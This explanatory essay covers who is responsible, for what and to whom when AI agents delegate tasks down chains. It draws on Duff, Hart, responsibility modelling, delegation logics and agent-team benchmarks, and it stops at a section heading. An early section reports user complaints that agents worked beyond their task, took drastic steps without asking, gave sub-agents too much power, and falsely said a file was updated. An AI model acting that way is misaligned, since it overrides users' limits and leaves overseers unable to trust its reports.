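# Responsible for what, and to whom: delegating tasks among artificial agents

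## The two relations and why delegation separates them

Delegation means giving a task to another party to carry out on one's behalf. People have always delegated to employees, contractors and relatives, and they now delegate much of their work to software. Every delegation raises the questions of who is responsible for the outcome and to whom that party must answer. The answers are obvious when one person asks another for a small favour, but not when the party that took on the task hands part of it to somebody else, as computer programs now do several times in a single job.

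### Agents, teams and delegation

An artificial agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings, decides what to do and does it. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with access to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment service. An agent can book a room for its user, while a chatbot only explains how to book one. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) describes delegation to an agent as a transfer of the authority to carry out a task, and points out that the user also gives up much of the say over how the work is done. For example, a user who tells an agent to fix a piece of code leaves it to decide almost everything about how to fix it.

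A team of agents is a set of agents that work on one job and exchange messages about it. Some teams have a hierarchy, in which a coordinating agent splits up the job and gives the parts to sub-agents. In others the agents are peers. Well before large language models, Norman and Reed worked out a formal logic of delegation in which either a user or an agent could hand over work. For example, a user might leave a purchase to a software agent, and an agent acting for one company might pass a goal to an agent acting for another.

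*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that delegation means assigning responsibility and authority as well as dividing up a task, so that somebody is accountable for the result. The delegator hands over the task and the delegatee takes it on. Either may be a human or a program, and an AI agent may delegate to a person. The paper excludes work simple enough for an ordinary subroutine, so a program that calls a calculator has not delegated anything in the paper's sense. When a delegatee delegates in turn, the result is a delegation chain.

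Users already complain about both relations, though not in these words. Mittal and colleagues examined 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and identified 4,367 that described an agent handling a delegated task in a way its user had not expected. Nearly 16% of the failures in those posts concerned the limits of the agent's job. Agents worked outside the task, took drastic steps without asking, or, in a few cases (42 of 6,623), brought in sub-agents they should not have or gave sub-agents too much power. Another 17% concerned what the agent told the user. One user found that one of 15 files had never been updated, although the agent had reported that it had.

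These percentages do not show how often agents fail, since people mostly post about what annoys them. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, and the failures they rated most serious were the ones they thought hardest to notice. When a failure is hard to notice, the user has little evidence except the agent's own report.

### Responsible for something, responsible to someone

Responsibility for something is a relation between an agent and a task or state of affairs that the agent must bring about or that others attribute to it afterwards. Responsibility to someone, or answerability, is a relation between the agent and another party that may demand an account, which is a report of what the agent did together with a justification. The party that owes the account is the account-giver, and the party entitled to it is the account-taker. Accountability is an arrangement in which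 the account-taker can demand an account, judge it and act on it.

*Responsibility Modelling and its Application to the Specification of Domain Knowledge* (Blyth, 1996) draws the two relations as separate lines on a diagram. One line runs from an agent to a state of affairs, and the other runs from the same agent to whoever gave it the responsibility. In Blyth's example, the London Ambulance Service was responsible for emergency ambulances across Greater London and responsible to a regional health authority.

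The two lines come as a pair there, but they need not. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, repeat a case from Dubnick, who writes on accountability in public administration. A bus passenger does not take the empty seat between two strangers, who start talking and eventually marry. The passenger is in a sense responsible for the marriage but owes nobody an explanation of it. The same can be true of a task not yet done. If someone resolves to repaint her own fence, nobody is entitled to ask her why she hasn't done it.

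The reverse case is just as familiar. A clerk at a shop's returns counter has to explain to a customer why a kettle failed within a week. The customer is right to ask the clerk, even though the clerk neither made the kettle nor chose to stock it.

Being answerable to someone also has limits. Antony Duff observes in *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?* (2005) that a university teacher answers to students and colleagues for her teaching, but not for her religious opinions unless they affect her academic work. Someone without standing may not be owed an answer at all. In an example from Duff's *Responsibility and Reciprocity* (2018), if I fail to turn up for a drink with a friend, the friend may call me to account, but a stranger who tries to do so can expect to be told that it is none of her business.

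Philosophers of law disagree about whether "responsible for" makes full sense without "responsible to". Duff holds that responsibility is answerability, meaning that a person is responsible to somebody for something, within a practice such as teaching or criminal law that settles who may ask for an answer. Gardner (2011), in *Relations of Responsibility*, replies that there is a more basic kind, the ability to explain oneself by giving one's reasons. Nobody owes this ability to anyone, but a person can owe someone the use of it, and that someone then has a right to the explanation. Gardner thinks that he and Duff disagree little here, which seems correct, since each accepts that the other's sense of the word exists.

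Duff and Gardner disagree about where the right to an explanation comes from. Duff requires some prior relationship between the two parties, such as friendship or shared citizenship, while Gardner doubts that one is necessary. In a chain of agents, the user at the top may never have dealt with the agent at the bottom. If Duff's view applies to software, somebody would have to say what connects them before the user could call that agent to account.

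Duff and Gardner both have people in mind, so the distinction may not carry over to artificial agents. Duff requires a responsible subject to recognise reasons and act on them, and Gardner holds that no rule can give this ability to a being that lacks it. Engineers who design teams of agents use "responsible" in a weaker sense. An agent is responsible for whatever someone has assigned to it, and responsible to whichever party may ask it for an account. One can check both without first settling what goes on inside the agent.

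Responsibility may also involve more than who is responsible, for what, and to whom. In *What is Responsibility?* (2006), Lenk credits the logician Bochenski with first treating it explicitly as a relation, then adds further elements. In Lenk's version, someone is responsible for something, to someone, before a body that judges or can impose sanctions, by some standard, and within some area of activity.

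Duff's example of English truancy law fills all six places. A parent is responsible for her child's attendance at school, and she answers for it to her fellow citizens, before a criminal court, by the standard of the Education Act 1996, in the area of schooling. Under that standard, she cannot defend herself by saying that she told the child to go and punished him when he did not. A delegator who says "I gave clear instructions" is offering much the same defence, and whether it succeeds depends on a standard that the parties may never have discussed.

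### Before and after the event

The same law gives the parent responsibility at two different times. Before the school day, she has a duty to make sure the child attends, which is forward-looking responsibility. If the child plays truant, she has to answer for the absence. This is backward-looking responsibility, which concerns credit or blame for what has already happened. Duff calls the two prospective and retrospective responsibility, and notes that the second depends on the first, since the law can hold the parent responsible for the absence only because it was her job to secure the child's attendance. Cranefield and Oren point out that an agent may be responsible for a failure in the backward-looking sense and still not deserve blame for it.

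Everyday English uses the word "responsible" in several senses, as the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart showed with a story about a drunken sea captain. Karin Boxer examines the story in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, meaning that it was a duty of his post. He drank every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning that he caused it, though he claimed the winter storms were responsible. Doctors thought him responsible for his actions, meaning sane, and the courts found him responsible for the deaths, meaning liable.

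Hart called the duty of a post role-responsibility, and he counted temporary arrangements as roles too. If two friends on a mountaineering trip agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps, each is responsible for a share. Delegation among agents is often temporary in this way, since an agent may hold its post for only a few minutes. Hart hesitated over very small duties, such as a soldier's order to pick up one piece of litter, which people would not normally call a responsibility. Boxer sees no great harm in calling these responsibilities too. For artificial agents the wider use is surely safer, because a single small payment can go badly wrong.

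Causation differs from both kinds of responsibility. A gale may cause damage to a roof, but it has no duty towards the roof and cannot answer to the owner.

Authority consists of the permissions and resources an agent may use for a task. An agent can be assigned to book a hotel without having access to a payment card. It can also have access to the card when it has no hotel to book.

Liability is exposure to consequences such as punishment or a bill. Gardner (2008) points out in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* that an insurer must pay for storm damage even though nobody did anything wrong. Conversely, a defendant may admit to damaging someone's property but escape liability because the damage prevented something worse.

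### What a chain does to the two relations

With one delegator and one delegatee, both relations involve the same pair. If a user asks an agent to book a table, the agent is responsible for the booking and responsible to the user. If that agent passes the booking to a second agent, the second agent does the work and takes its instructions from the first, and the user may not know that it exists. The user can then ask the first agent about a booking that the second agent made.

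Human organisations have long dealt with this separation. In Blyth's example, a head of department is responsible for hiring staff, several people conduct the interviews, and a university administrator may make the offer. The university's offices and job titles help an outsider work out whom to ask. Software may leave only a log, which tends to record the last step.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) describes one way delegation can go wrong. Agent A gives a task to agent B. B uses a third-party add-on, which calls an outside service, and the service returns sensitive data. The log includes B's call to the service, but not that A started the task or that the add-on was chosen along the way. A reader of the log can identify the program that acted but can't trace the task back to the one that requested it.

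Errors also pass easily down a chain of agents. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. They argue that current AI models comply with nearly anything that does not trigger a safety rule. In a chain of three or more agents, a small misunderstanding by the first can then reach the last uncorrected, because each agent forwards what it received. They want agents that sometimes stop and question an instruction even when it looks harmless.

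### A workshop for $6,000

Suppose a user asks a coordinating agent to arrange a workshop on a $6,000 budget. The coordinator divides the work between a venue agent and a catering agent and keeps $500. The venue agent then asks a payment agent to pay a deposit.

| Delegator | Delegatee | Task | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Coordinating agent | Arrange the workshop | $6,000 |
| Coordinating agent | Venue agent | Arrange the venue | $4,000 |
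| Coordinating agent | Catering agent | Arrange the catering | $1,500 |
| Venue agent | Payment agent | Pay the deposit | $1,000 |

The venue agent passes on the wrong date. Nobody checks it, and the $1,000 deposit is gone.

The cause of the failure is easy to state, but it leaves most questions about responsibility open. The payment agent may have done everything asked of it if its task was to send $1,000, but not if its task was to secure a room for the day of the workshop. The venue agent got the date wrong, but the coordinator chose the venue agent and could have checked the date against the user's request. The coordinator may have passed all its responsibility for the venue to the venue agent along with the $4,000, or it may have kept some, possibly including responsibility for checking dates. It would help to know whether anyone had recorded whose job the checking was. The catering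 agent had no part in the mistake, but it may still share responsibility for the failure if the agents took on the workshop as a team.

It is also unclear who may ask for an account. The user dealt only with the coordinator, and the payment agent apparently dealt only with the venue agent. Can the user demand an account from the payment agent directly, or must the question and answer pass through each agent in the chain? Did the venue agent have the authority to bring in a payment agent, and could the payment agent have known whether it did? Someone has also lost $1,000. A program is not a legal person (a human being or an organisation that can own assets and be sued), so even after a full and honest account from all four agents, the user would still need to find someone to repay the money.

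## Recording who is responsible, for what, and to whom

A written record, made before the work began, would have settled much of the argument over the lost deposit. A delegator can draw one up in four steps:

1. List the outcomes that the job needs, including what has to happen if something goes wrong.
2. Name one holder for each outcome.
3. Name the party to whom that holder answers.
4. State the standard that the outcome must meet, and the time limit.

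The list should contain outcomes, such as "The workshop has a room on the right day", rather than activities, such as "Send $1,000 to the venue", because an agent can finish an activity without achieving the outcome.

Current software makes the fourth step awkward. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) points out that the protocols agents use to pass work to one another provide no way to specify a budget, a deadline or criteria for success. A delegator can still write a deadline into its request, but the protocol treats it as ordinary text.

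A record of responsibilities needs information that a log of exchanges between agents can leave out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging every such exchange, including the caller, the agent called, the task, the permissions used and the result ("completed", "failed" or "rejected"). These entries let a reader follow a chain of calls. But the entry for the deposit would read "completed", since the payment agent did send $1,000. The log has no field for what the money was meant to secure, or for who may complain if the room is free on the wrong day.

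### Responsibilities, roles and actions

Responsibility records date back to the 1990s and come from requirements engineering, the work of finding out what a computer system has to do before anyone builds it. *Responsibility modelling as a technique for organisational requirements definition* (Strens and Dobson, 1994) represents the structure of an organisation as a network of responsibility relationships. Blyth's record lists the holder, the state of affairs, the party the holder answers to, the roles through which the holder can meet the responsibility, and the type of responsibility, such as accountability or legal liability. It has no entry for a standard or a deadline, so the fourth step above is an addition.

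Blyth separates responsibilities from roles and actions. A responsibility is for a state of affairs, and it explains why an agent does something. A role is what the agent has to do to change or maintain that state of affairs, and actions are how the agent does it. In one of Blyth's examples, Peter is responsible for receiving and evaluating complaints about dentists, and he has a role for each of these tasks. Deciding whether a complaint is valid is an action, which he may take only after collecting information from both the dentist and the patient. Blyth calls such a condition a guard. Another guard might restrict Peter's roles to between 9:00 and 17:00.

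The holder of a responsibility need not perform all the roles that go with it. Some roles consist of doing the work and others of delegating it. A record of roles alone would therefore leave out whoever delegated the work.

Simpson (2017), in *Formalised responsibility modelling for automated socio-technical systems analysis*, points out that Strens and Dobson's early responsibility model left resources to a separate model, so it could not show, for example, that a responsibility depends on having a vehicle.

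### The London Ambulance Service

In Blyth's model, the London Ambulance Service meets its responsibility to the regional health authority for emergency cover through six roles.

A citizen reports an emergency to a control assistant. A central resource allocator then removes duplicate calls and decides which of three divisions will respond. Someone in the next role picks a vehicle, a dispatcher notifies the crew, and the crew provides the care. Blyth breaks each role down into actions. To receive a report, for example, the control assistant answers the phone, writes down the details as the citizen gives them, and passes the job on.

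The sequence shows who does what, but not to whom the dispatcher answers. Blyth addresses this by asking to whom the performer of each role answers. Each answer produces a new record with its own holder and account-taker, so the model can grow downwards as a delegation chain does.

Even this small model doesn't match Blyth's description of how the service works. Blyth writes that a divisional resource allocator chooses the vehicle, but in the model a control assistant does. This is probably a slip, but after a failure it would point an investigator to the wrong person.

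The first role is unusual because the citizen does not work for the service. The service depends on people to report emergencies, but a passer-by who fails to phone has broken no promise to it.

### Why depending on someone does not make them accountable

In *The Thing Itself Speaks*, Chopra and Singh examine the same gap in a standard example from requirements engineering, a program for scheduling meetings. Earlier models of the program recorded that the organiser depends on the participants to attend. Chopra and Singh object that this dependence does not show whether a participant is accountable for attending, or to whom. If a colleague never replied to the invitation, the organiser may need her there but has no grounds to complain when she stays away.

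They replace the dependency with a conditional rule. If an invitee has accepted, she is accountable to the organiser for attending, unless the organiser tells her otherwise. The same dependency could also be compatible with a different rule, under which the organiser is accountable to an important guest for making sure everyone else turns up.

One meeting can involve several account-takers. In Chopra and Singh's sample rules, the organiser answers to the employer for the purpose of the meeting, for keeping it between 10 a.m. and 3 p.m., and for seeing that the lights are off afterwards. The invitees answer to the employer for clearing away whatever they brought. The organiser also depends on the scheduling program, but Chopra and Singh do not call the program accountable because they reserve the word for people and organisations.

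The person who performed an action may not be the one who must answer for it. If a nurse leaks a patient's records, the patient may hold the hospital accountable instead of the nurse. Chopra and Singh conclude that tracing actions helps with accountability but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

In the workshop example, the catering agent needs a delivery address and depends on the venue agent to find one. But the venue agent is responsible for the room only to the coordinating agent, unless someone has recorded otherwise.

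### Eight ways an assignment can go wrong

Sommerville's *Models for Responsibility Assignment* distinguishes causal from consequential responsibility. Causal responsibility, despite its name, is a duty to make something happen or prevent it, rather than the fact of having caused it. Consequential responsibility determines who gets the credit or the blame. A janitor may have causal responsibility for checking a building's doors every two hours, while the security officer has consequential responsibility for the building's security.

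Sommerville says a program can hold causal responsibility but not consequential responsibility. Dobson, Sommerville and Dewsbury, in *Introduction*, add that an agent can sometimes delegate causal responsibility but normally cannot delegate consequential responsibility.

If the janitor follows the procedure and a burglar still gets in, the blame falls by default on whoever has consequential responsibility for the goal, unless the record assigns it to someone else, such as the designer of the procedure. Sommerville also wants evidence attached to each goal, such as a list of who came in and reports of unlocked windows. Without it, nobody could judge whether the holder of the responsibility had done enough.

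Sommerville lists six vulnerabilities in how people assign responsibilities, and two more that arise when the lines of responsibility do not match the lines of management.

| Vulnerability | What is wrong | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Unassigned | Nobody holds a critical task | An entry without a holder, most often for an exceptional case |
| Duplicated | Two agents each believe the task is theirs | Entries under different holders that overlap |
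| Uncommunicated | The holder does not know about the assignment | Surprise when someone goes through the list with the holders |
| Misassigned | The holder lacks the competence or resources | The holder objects, or the task needs something the holder does not have |
| Overload | The holder cannot do everything assigned to it | Too many entries under one name once all the lists are together |
| Fragility | Nobody can take over if the holder is unavailable | A critical entry with no backup |
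| Responsibility without authority | The holder cannot direct the people whose work it needs | Those people report to somebody else |
| Conflicting authorities | The holder's manager is not the party it answers to for the task | The two sit in different branches of the organisation chart |

Some of these signs need adapting for software. A team of agents has no meetings where a member could express surprise at learning it holds a responsibility, so the sign that a responsibility was never communicated would have to be a missing acknowledgement.

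Naming a single holder does not make the arrangement fragile if the record also names a backup and states when the backup takes over. In Sommerville's example, a junior doctor on night duty must call a more experienced doctor to take over a patient whose condition is beyond her. The record names both doctors, but only one is responsible for the patient at any moment.

Sommerville describes a hospital where conflicting authorities caused trouble. Ward nurses had to update a database whenever a bed became free. They answered to an administrator for this, but their own manager was the nursing director. Some deliberately delayed updates to keep beds for patients they knew were due for planned operations. When the database showed no free beds, the bed manager phoned the wards or walked round them to check. Even the administrators accepted that this was often the best way to balance their needs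 against those of patients. An accurate chart of who was supposed to update the database would still have misled anyone who relied on it.

Even an emergency plan can leave a task unassigned without anyone noticing. Simpson describes a study of flood evacuation in northern England in which modellers found that no organisation had the job of collecting information about evacuees. Every organisation had assumed the information would be available. Simpson doubts how much the modelling added in cases like this, since people who knew the field well might have noticed the same things without it. But the people who wrote the evacuation plan presumably knew the field well and still left the task unassigned.

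### Checking that every step has a holder

The first vulnerability in the table is the easiest for a program to detect. *Robustness based on Accountability in Multiagent Organizations* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2021) defines a test for it. In the paper's notation, R(x, u) means that agent x is responsible for task u. A task may be a workflow made up of smaller steps, and a step is atomic if the workflow does not divide it further. A set of responsibilities covers the workflow u if, for every atomic step u′ in u, the set contains R(x, u′) for some agent x.

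Their example is a yoghurt production line:

production = (takeCup ∧ enableFiller) · fillCup · putLid

The symbol ∧ means that both steps must happen, in either order, and the dot means that the steps before it must happen first. In this workflow, a robotic arm takes a cup and a filler moves into place, then the line fills the cup and puts on the lid. These are four atomic steps, so the test requires somebody to be responsible for each. If nobody is responsible for the lid, the assignment fails. Under the strict definition, it fails even if somebody is responsible for "production" as a whole.

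The test is easy to run, but it is also easy to pass. An assignment passes even if two agents are both responsible for the lid step, or if one overworked agent is responsible for all four steps. It also passes if nobody has named whom the agents answer to, which Baldoni and colleagues handle through separate accountability agreements. The most important limit is that the test covers only steps in the workflow. If nobody thought about what to do when the filler jams, the workflow has no step for it, and the test can't show that nobody is responsible. Sommerville says unassigned responsibilities usually arise this way, because designers tend to plan for what normally happens.

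### Keeping the record up to date

Sommerville warns that a responsibility model can be inaccurate, out of date, or so detailed that nobody can follow it. Revising the model occasionally may be enough for a hospital, but a team of agents may create and hand over tasks every few seconds, so its record has to change along with the work.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling*, keep such a record automatically. For each piece of work, they store a status and either the assigned agent or a mark that there is none, and they link every change to the action and evidence behind it. Their eight statuses include "closed", which means the agent has finished, and "accepted", which means the result has passed a check. The payment of the workshop deposit would be "closed", but it should not have been "accepted".

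Auditing every proposed change and repairing faults raised final task performance by 15.1 percentage points in controlled runs and 31.0 points in runs with real language models, compared with passively observing the same information. Both set-ups had the full record, so the gain came from acting on it.

In *AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026), a framework for teams of agents released in October 2026, the record also controls when work may start. The framework divides a job into task units, each with a goal, an expected result, conditions for acceptance and exactly one responsible agent. That agent does the work and any revisions, and it may hold several units. A supervising agent remains accountable for the larger objective that the unit serves and normally reviews the result.

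A result is accepted only if it meets the recorded conditions and the reviewer approves it. A unit that needs other units' results cannot start until all of those results are accepted. When a unit fails or a reply does not arrive in time, the supervising agent must decide what happens next.

Li and colleagues tested AutoSwarm on three sets of tasks. The first, LongCLI-Bench, has 20 long programming tasks, and an attempt passes only if the new code works and the existing functions still do. With three different language models, AutoSwarm's pass rate was 10, 12.5 and 15 percentage points higher than that of a single agent using the same model. The researchers ran each set-up twice, so these gains amount to four, five and six extra passes in 40 attempts. AutoSwarm also met every criterion on 41.25% of 80 investment-banking tasks from APEX-Agents 1.1, compared with a published 35.3% for the same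 model on its own.

The third set, Plancraft, is more useful for judging the record, because Li and colleagues also tested AutoSwarm on it with parts removed. It has 117 problems set in a simulation of the game Minecraft, in which agents must craft an item or recognise that they cannot. Each set-up below used the same language model and was run once.

| Set-up | Problems solved, of 117 |
|---|---|
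| AutoSwarm | 87 |
| AutoSwarm without written requirements for each result | 82 |
| Agents working in parallel without exchanging messages | 82 |
| AutoSwarm without review by the supervising agent | 72 |
| Single agent | 71 |
| One coordinator with three members | 57 |
| Group discussion followed by a vote | 46 |

Without the review, AutoSwarm solved 15 fewer problems and barely beat a single agent, even though it still had the written requirements. A standard seems to help little if nobody checks the work against it. The requirements themselves made a difference of five problems, which could be luck in a single run. Adding a coordinator did not help by itself, since the team with a coordinator did much worse than the single agent.

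Both reduced versions of AutoSwarm still named an agent for every unit, so the experiment does not show how much naming one contributes. One programming case that Li and colleagues selected suggests a benefit. A single agent left one of three required modules as an empty stub, whereas AutoSwarm gave each module to a different agent and tested all three.

### A record for the workshop

Suppose the user wants the workshop to take place on 12 March. The coordinating agent could have drawn up this record before anybody spent money:

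| Outcome | Holder | Answers to | Standard | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The workshop can go ahead | Coordinating agent | User | Room and food for 12 March, for at most $6,000 | 1 March |
| The workshop has a room | Venue agent | Coordinating agent | Booking for 12 March, for at most $4,000 | 10 February |
| The date on the booking is right | Nobody | Nobody | Same date as in the user's request | Before the deposit goes out |
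| The venue has its deposit | Payment agent | Venue agent | $1,000, sent to the venue named on the booking | 12 February |
| The workshop has food | Catering agent | Coordinating agent | Delivery on 12 March, for at most $1,500 | 1 March |
| If the venue cancels, the workshop has another room | Coordinating agent | User | Extra cost within the $500 it kept back | Two days after the cancellation |

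The third row fails the coverage test. The coordinating agent's responsibility for the whole workshop is not enough, because the test requires a holder for the check itself. The venue agent's own standard includes the date, but an agent that has misread a date is unlikely to notice the mistake. The payment agent is the last to act before the money goes out, but it never saw the user's request, so giving it the check would be a misassignment.

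The coordinating agent has the original request, so it should be responsible to the user for comparing the two dates. If the deposit also depended on the result, as it would in AutoSwarm, the payment agent could not send the $1,000 until the coordinating agent had made the comparison.

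## Deciding what passes to the delegatee and what the delegator keeps

In the workshop record, the coordinating agent has handed over the search for a room but seems to have kept some responsibility for the result, since it must still make sure the workshop can go ahead.

A delegator can transfer a responsibility entirely, share it with the delegatee, or keep it while the delegatee does the work. The delegator may have to make this choice more than once for a single task, because one agent can have the duty to do the work while another can be blamed if it goes wrong.

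### Transferring, sharing or keeping

In *Delegation of Obligations and Responsibility*, Ben Ghorbel-Talbi, Cuppens and colleagues distinguish functional responsibility, the duty to carry out the task, from liability, which includes exposure to blame. The delegator can share functional responsibility or forward all of it, but can't keep all of it, since then it would not have delegated anything. The delegator can keep, share or forward liability. Whatever it chooses, the delegatee is also liable to the delegator, because the delegation creates a new obligation between them.

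Their example is an academic conference. A reviewer who passes a paper to an outside reviewer forwards the work but keeps the liability. If the review is late, the first reviewer answers to the programme committee chair, and the outside reviewer answers to the first. A PhD student might instead transfer the liability for a review to a supervisor, if the supervisor consents, and still help with the work.

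The last agent in a chain can be liable to the party at the top only if every delegator along the way shares or forwards that liability. Suppose the coordinating agent passes a task to the venue agent but keeps its liability to the user, and the venue agent passes the task to a third agent and shares its own liability. The third agent may be liable to the coordinating agent, but it can't be liable to the user.

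A complete transfer gives the user one agent to ask, but it isn't the agent the user chose. The coordinating agent also loses much of its reason to pick a good delegatee. If two agents share the duty to do the work, each may leave it to the other. If the coordinating agent keeps the liability, the user can go back to the agent it dealt with, but that agent must answer for mistakes it may not have been able to see. This last problem is probably the easiest to reduce, since the coordinating agent can check the work.

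### Whether anything has passed at all

Responsibility passes only if the delegatee has taken the task on. Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, call it "weak delegation" when agent A builds agent B's action into its own plan without an agreement. A wants a result, believes that B can and will produce it in time, prefers to get it that way, and decides not to produce it itself. B may not know that A is relying on it. The catering agent relies on the venue agent for an address in this way, so no responsibility passes between them.

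In strict delegation, A asks B to do a task, B accepts, and each knows that the other understands the arrangement. B is then socially committed to A, meaning B is obligated to A to do it.

Only some delegatees can refuse a task. Longin and Nguyen, in *Delegation as a communicative act*, give the example of a car owner who asks a mechanic for a repair. The request permits the mechanic to work on the car, which was forbidden before, but the mechanic may still say no. When a company president sends an employee to represent the company at a press meeting, the employee can't refuse, and the order creates an obligation at once. A coordinating agent that contacts an outside venue agent is more like the car owner, so it should wait for the venue agent to accept before treating the room as that agent's job.

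The delegator also decides how much to specify. Falcone and Castelfranchi call a delegation closed if the delegator specifies every action and open if it specifies only a result, with many degrees in between. "Find a room for 12 March" is fairly open, so the delegatee does the searching, comparing and choosing as well as the booking. Checking the result is a separate action. A can keep the check, give it to B, give it to a third agent, or drop it. In the workshop, the coordinating agent dropped the check on the date, apparently without deciding to.

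B may also do more than A asked, which Falcone and Castelfranchi call overhelp. If a venue agent tries to help by ordering lunch along with the room, it may duplicate an order the catering agent has already placed.

### Acting through another

In *A Logic of Delegation*, Norman and Reed (2009) work out precisely how a delegator can stay responsible for what it delegates. They separate responsibility for a state of affairs, such as the venue having its deposit, from responsibility for an action, such as sending the deposit. An agent can be responsible for an action that another agent performs. For example, a lecturer who asks a colleague to cover a class is still responsible for the teaching of that class.

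Their logic rests largely on two principles. Under the success axiom, if an agent is responsible for a state of affairs, that state of affairs holds, and if an agent is responsible for an action, somebody performs it. The second principle is an old legal maxim, *qui facit per alium facit per se*, roughly "whoever acts through another has acted". Under this principle, if one agent is responsible for a second agent being responsible for something, the first agent is responsible for it too.

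S stands for responsibility for a state and T for responsibility for an action. The small letter after S or T names the agent, A is a state, α is an action, and the arrow means "if ... then".

| Principle | For a state | For an action |
|---|---|---|
| Success | SxA → A | Txα → α |
| Acting through another | SxSyA → SxA | SxTyα → Txα |

An agent's being responsible for something is itself a state of affairs, so other agents can be responsible for it, and the symbols can form a chain. Suppose the coordinating agent (x) has the venue agent (y) get the payment agent (z) to pay the deposit (α), and the payment goes through. The starting point is SxSyTzα. The coordinating agent is responsible for the venue agent's being responsible for the payment agent's being responsible for the payment. Two steps shorten this:

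1. Tzα is a state of affairs, so it can take the place of A in SxSyA → SxA. The result is SxTzα: the coordinating agent is responsible for the payment agent's being responsible for the payment.
2. In SxTyα → Txα, z can take the place of y. The result is Txα: the coordinating agent is responsible for the payment.

The other two agents are also responsible for the same payment. By the success axiom, the starting point implies SyTzα. From this, the maxim gives Tyα and the success axiom gives Tzα. Norman and Reed describe delegation as a transfer of responsibility, but in their logic the delegator remains responsible after delegating.

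The result depends on what the coordinating agent brought about. If it only made the venue agent responsible for the payment, and the venue agent brought in the payment agent on its own initiative, the premises are SxTyα and SyTzα. The coordinating agent is still responsible for the payment, but SxTzα no longer follows. A delegator can therefore be responsible for the outcome of a task without being responsible for the choice of who carried it out.

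For states, anyone who rejects the maxim must reject another rule too. Norman and Reed also accept that an agent responsible for two things together is responsible for each of them. By the success axiom, "y is responsible for A" is equivalent to "y is responsible for A, and A holds". So if x is responsible for y being responsible for A, x is responsible for both parts of the second statement, one of which is A.

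### Why one theory of agency has no room for the maxim

Belnap and Perloff's rival theory of agency rules out this way of acting through another. In their theory, an agent sees to it that A only if its choice guarantees A and it had another choice that would not have guaranteed A. They also assume that agents choose independently, so every combination of the choices open to them at a given moment is possible.

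Suppose the coordinating agent's choice guaranteed that the venue agent would see to the booking. To see to it, the venue agent must have had another option, such as doing nothing. The independence assumption means that the coordinating agent could have made the same choice while the venue agent did nothing, so its choice guaranteed nothing about the venue agent. Norman and Reed cite a proof by the logician Chellas that, for this reason, SxSyA is false in the rival theory whenever x and y are different agents. The maxim is then true but useless, because its "if" part is never true.

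Belnap and Perloff's theory is about control, and an agent does not control another agent that is free to choose. Norman and Reed want to describe what is true after one agent carries out another's instruction. The coordinating agent can reasonably count as responsible for a booking it ordered, even though the venue agent could have ignored the order.

### The released patient

Delegators often make something possible without asking for it. To describe this, Norman and Reed add the symbol F, which means "at some point in a possible future". Their example is a mental health consultant who releases a patient from a psychiatric ward. The patient goes home and murders his family. Their reasoning starts with three lines:

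1. The consultant is responsible for its being possible that the patient is at home.
2. By assumption, it is possible for the patient to be at home exactly when it is possible for him to be responsible for the murders.
3. The consultant is therefore responsible for its being possible that the patient is responsible for the murders.

If x is the consultant and A is the state in which the family has been murdered, two conclusions are possible. The weaker is SxFA, that the consultant is responsible for the possibility of the murders. This fits a charge of negligence, which would also depend on whether the consultant could have known about line 2. The stronger is FSxA, that the consultant may come to be responsible for the murders themselves, which would support much more serious charges. Norman and Reed prefer the weaker conclusion and argue that legal systems do not generally accept the stronger.

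The argument depends mainly on line 2. Norman and Reed's rule for replacing one statement with another strictly requires the two to be equivalent in every situation the model covers, and a fact about one patient seems unlikely to meet that requirement. The weaker conclusion also holds from the moment of release, even if the patient never hurts anybody, because it requires only a possible future.

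A coordinating agent that hands over $4,000 without arranging a check is in a position like the consultant's. It has made a bad payment possible, which is more or less serious depending on what it knew about the venue agent, but it did not misread the date itself.

### Forbidding further delegation

A delegator may want a particular agent to do the work. In an example from Norman and Reed, x asks y to write a report because y is the best report writer in the team, so x does not want y to pass the job on. Their solution is to add a guard to the instruction:

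Tyα ∧ ¬SyTzα, for every other agent z

Here ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Agent y must be responsible for the report and must not be responsible for any other agent's being responsible for it.

The wording is roundabout for two reasons. A ban on an action called "delegating" would not work, because agents can delegate by ordering, asking or hinting, and the logic has no single action that covers all of these. A ban on z's being responsible for the report would be too broad, because someone else may already have made z responsible for it, in which case y has done nothing wrong under the guard. Norman and Reed also describe the opposite instruction, to delegate, as when a dissatisfied customer tells a builder to find someone who can do the plastering properly.

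An order not to delegate covers only the task it names. A venue agent told not to delegate the booking could still ask a payment agent to send the deposit, because paying is a different action from booking. The delegator therefore has to list every part of the work that it doesn't want passed on.

Ben Ghorbel-Talbi and colleagues use permissions for the same purpose. In their model, an attempt to delegate has no effect unless a rule allows it, and a ban overrides a permission. A rule can apply to one delegation or to every later one in the chain. It can also allow an agent to pass on the work but forbid it to pass on the liability. A user could then let the coordinating agent bring in help while keeping that agent liable.

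### To whom the delegatee answers

S and T each link a holder to a task. Neither specifies whom the holder answers to, so "responsible to" has to be represented separately. Norman and Reed represent it as a social commitment created by an instruction. If x has authority over y and tells y to do α, the resulting commitment between them is written SCOMM(x, y, Tyα), though they note that any suitable notation would do. If y then passes the task to z, that creates a second commitment, SCOMM(y, z, Tzα).

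No rule joins the two commitments. In the workshop example, responsibility for the payment reaches the coordinating agent in two steps, but the payment agent is still committed only to the venue agent. The coordinating agent is then responsible for a payment without having any claim on the agent that made it. Ben Ghorbel-Talbi and colleagues avoid this gap by naming both parties in every obligation, which lets them work out who is liable to whom along a chain.

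### Tasks that fail or are still open

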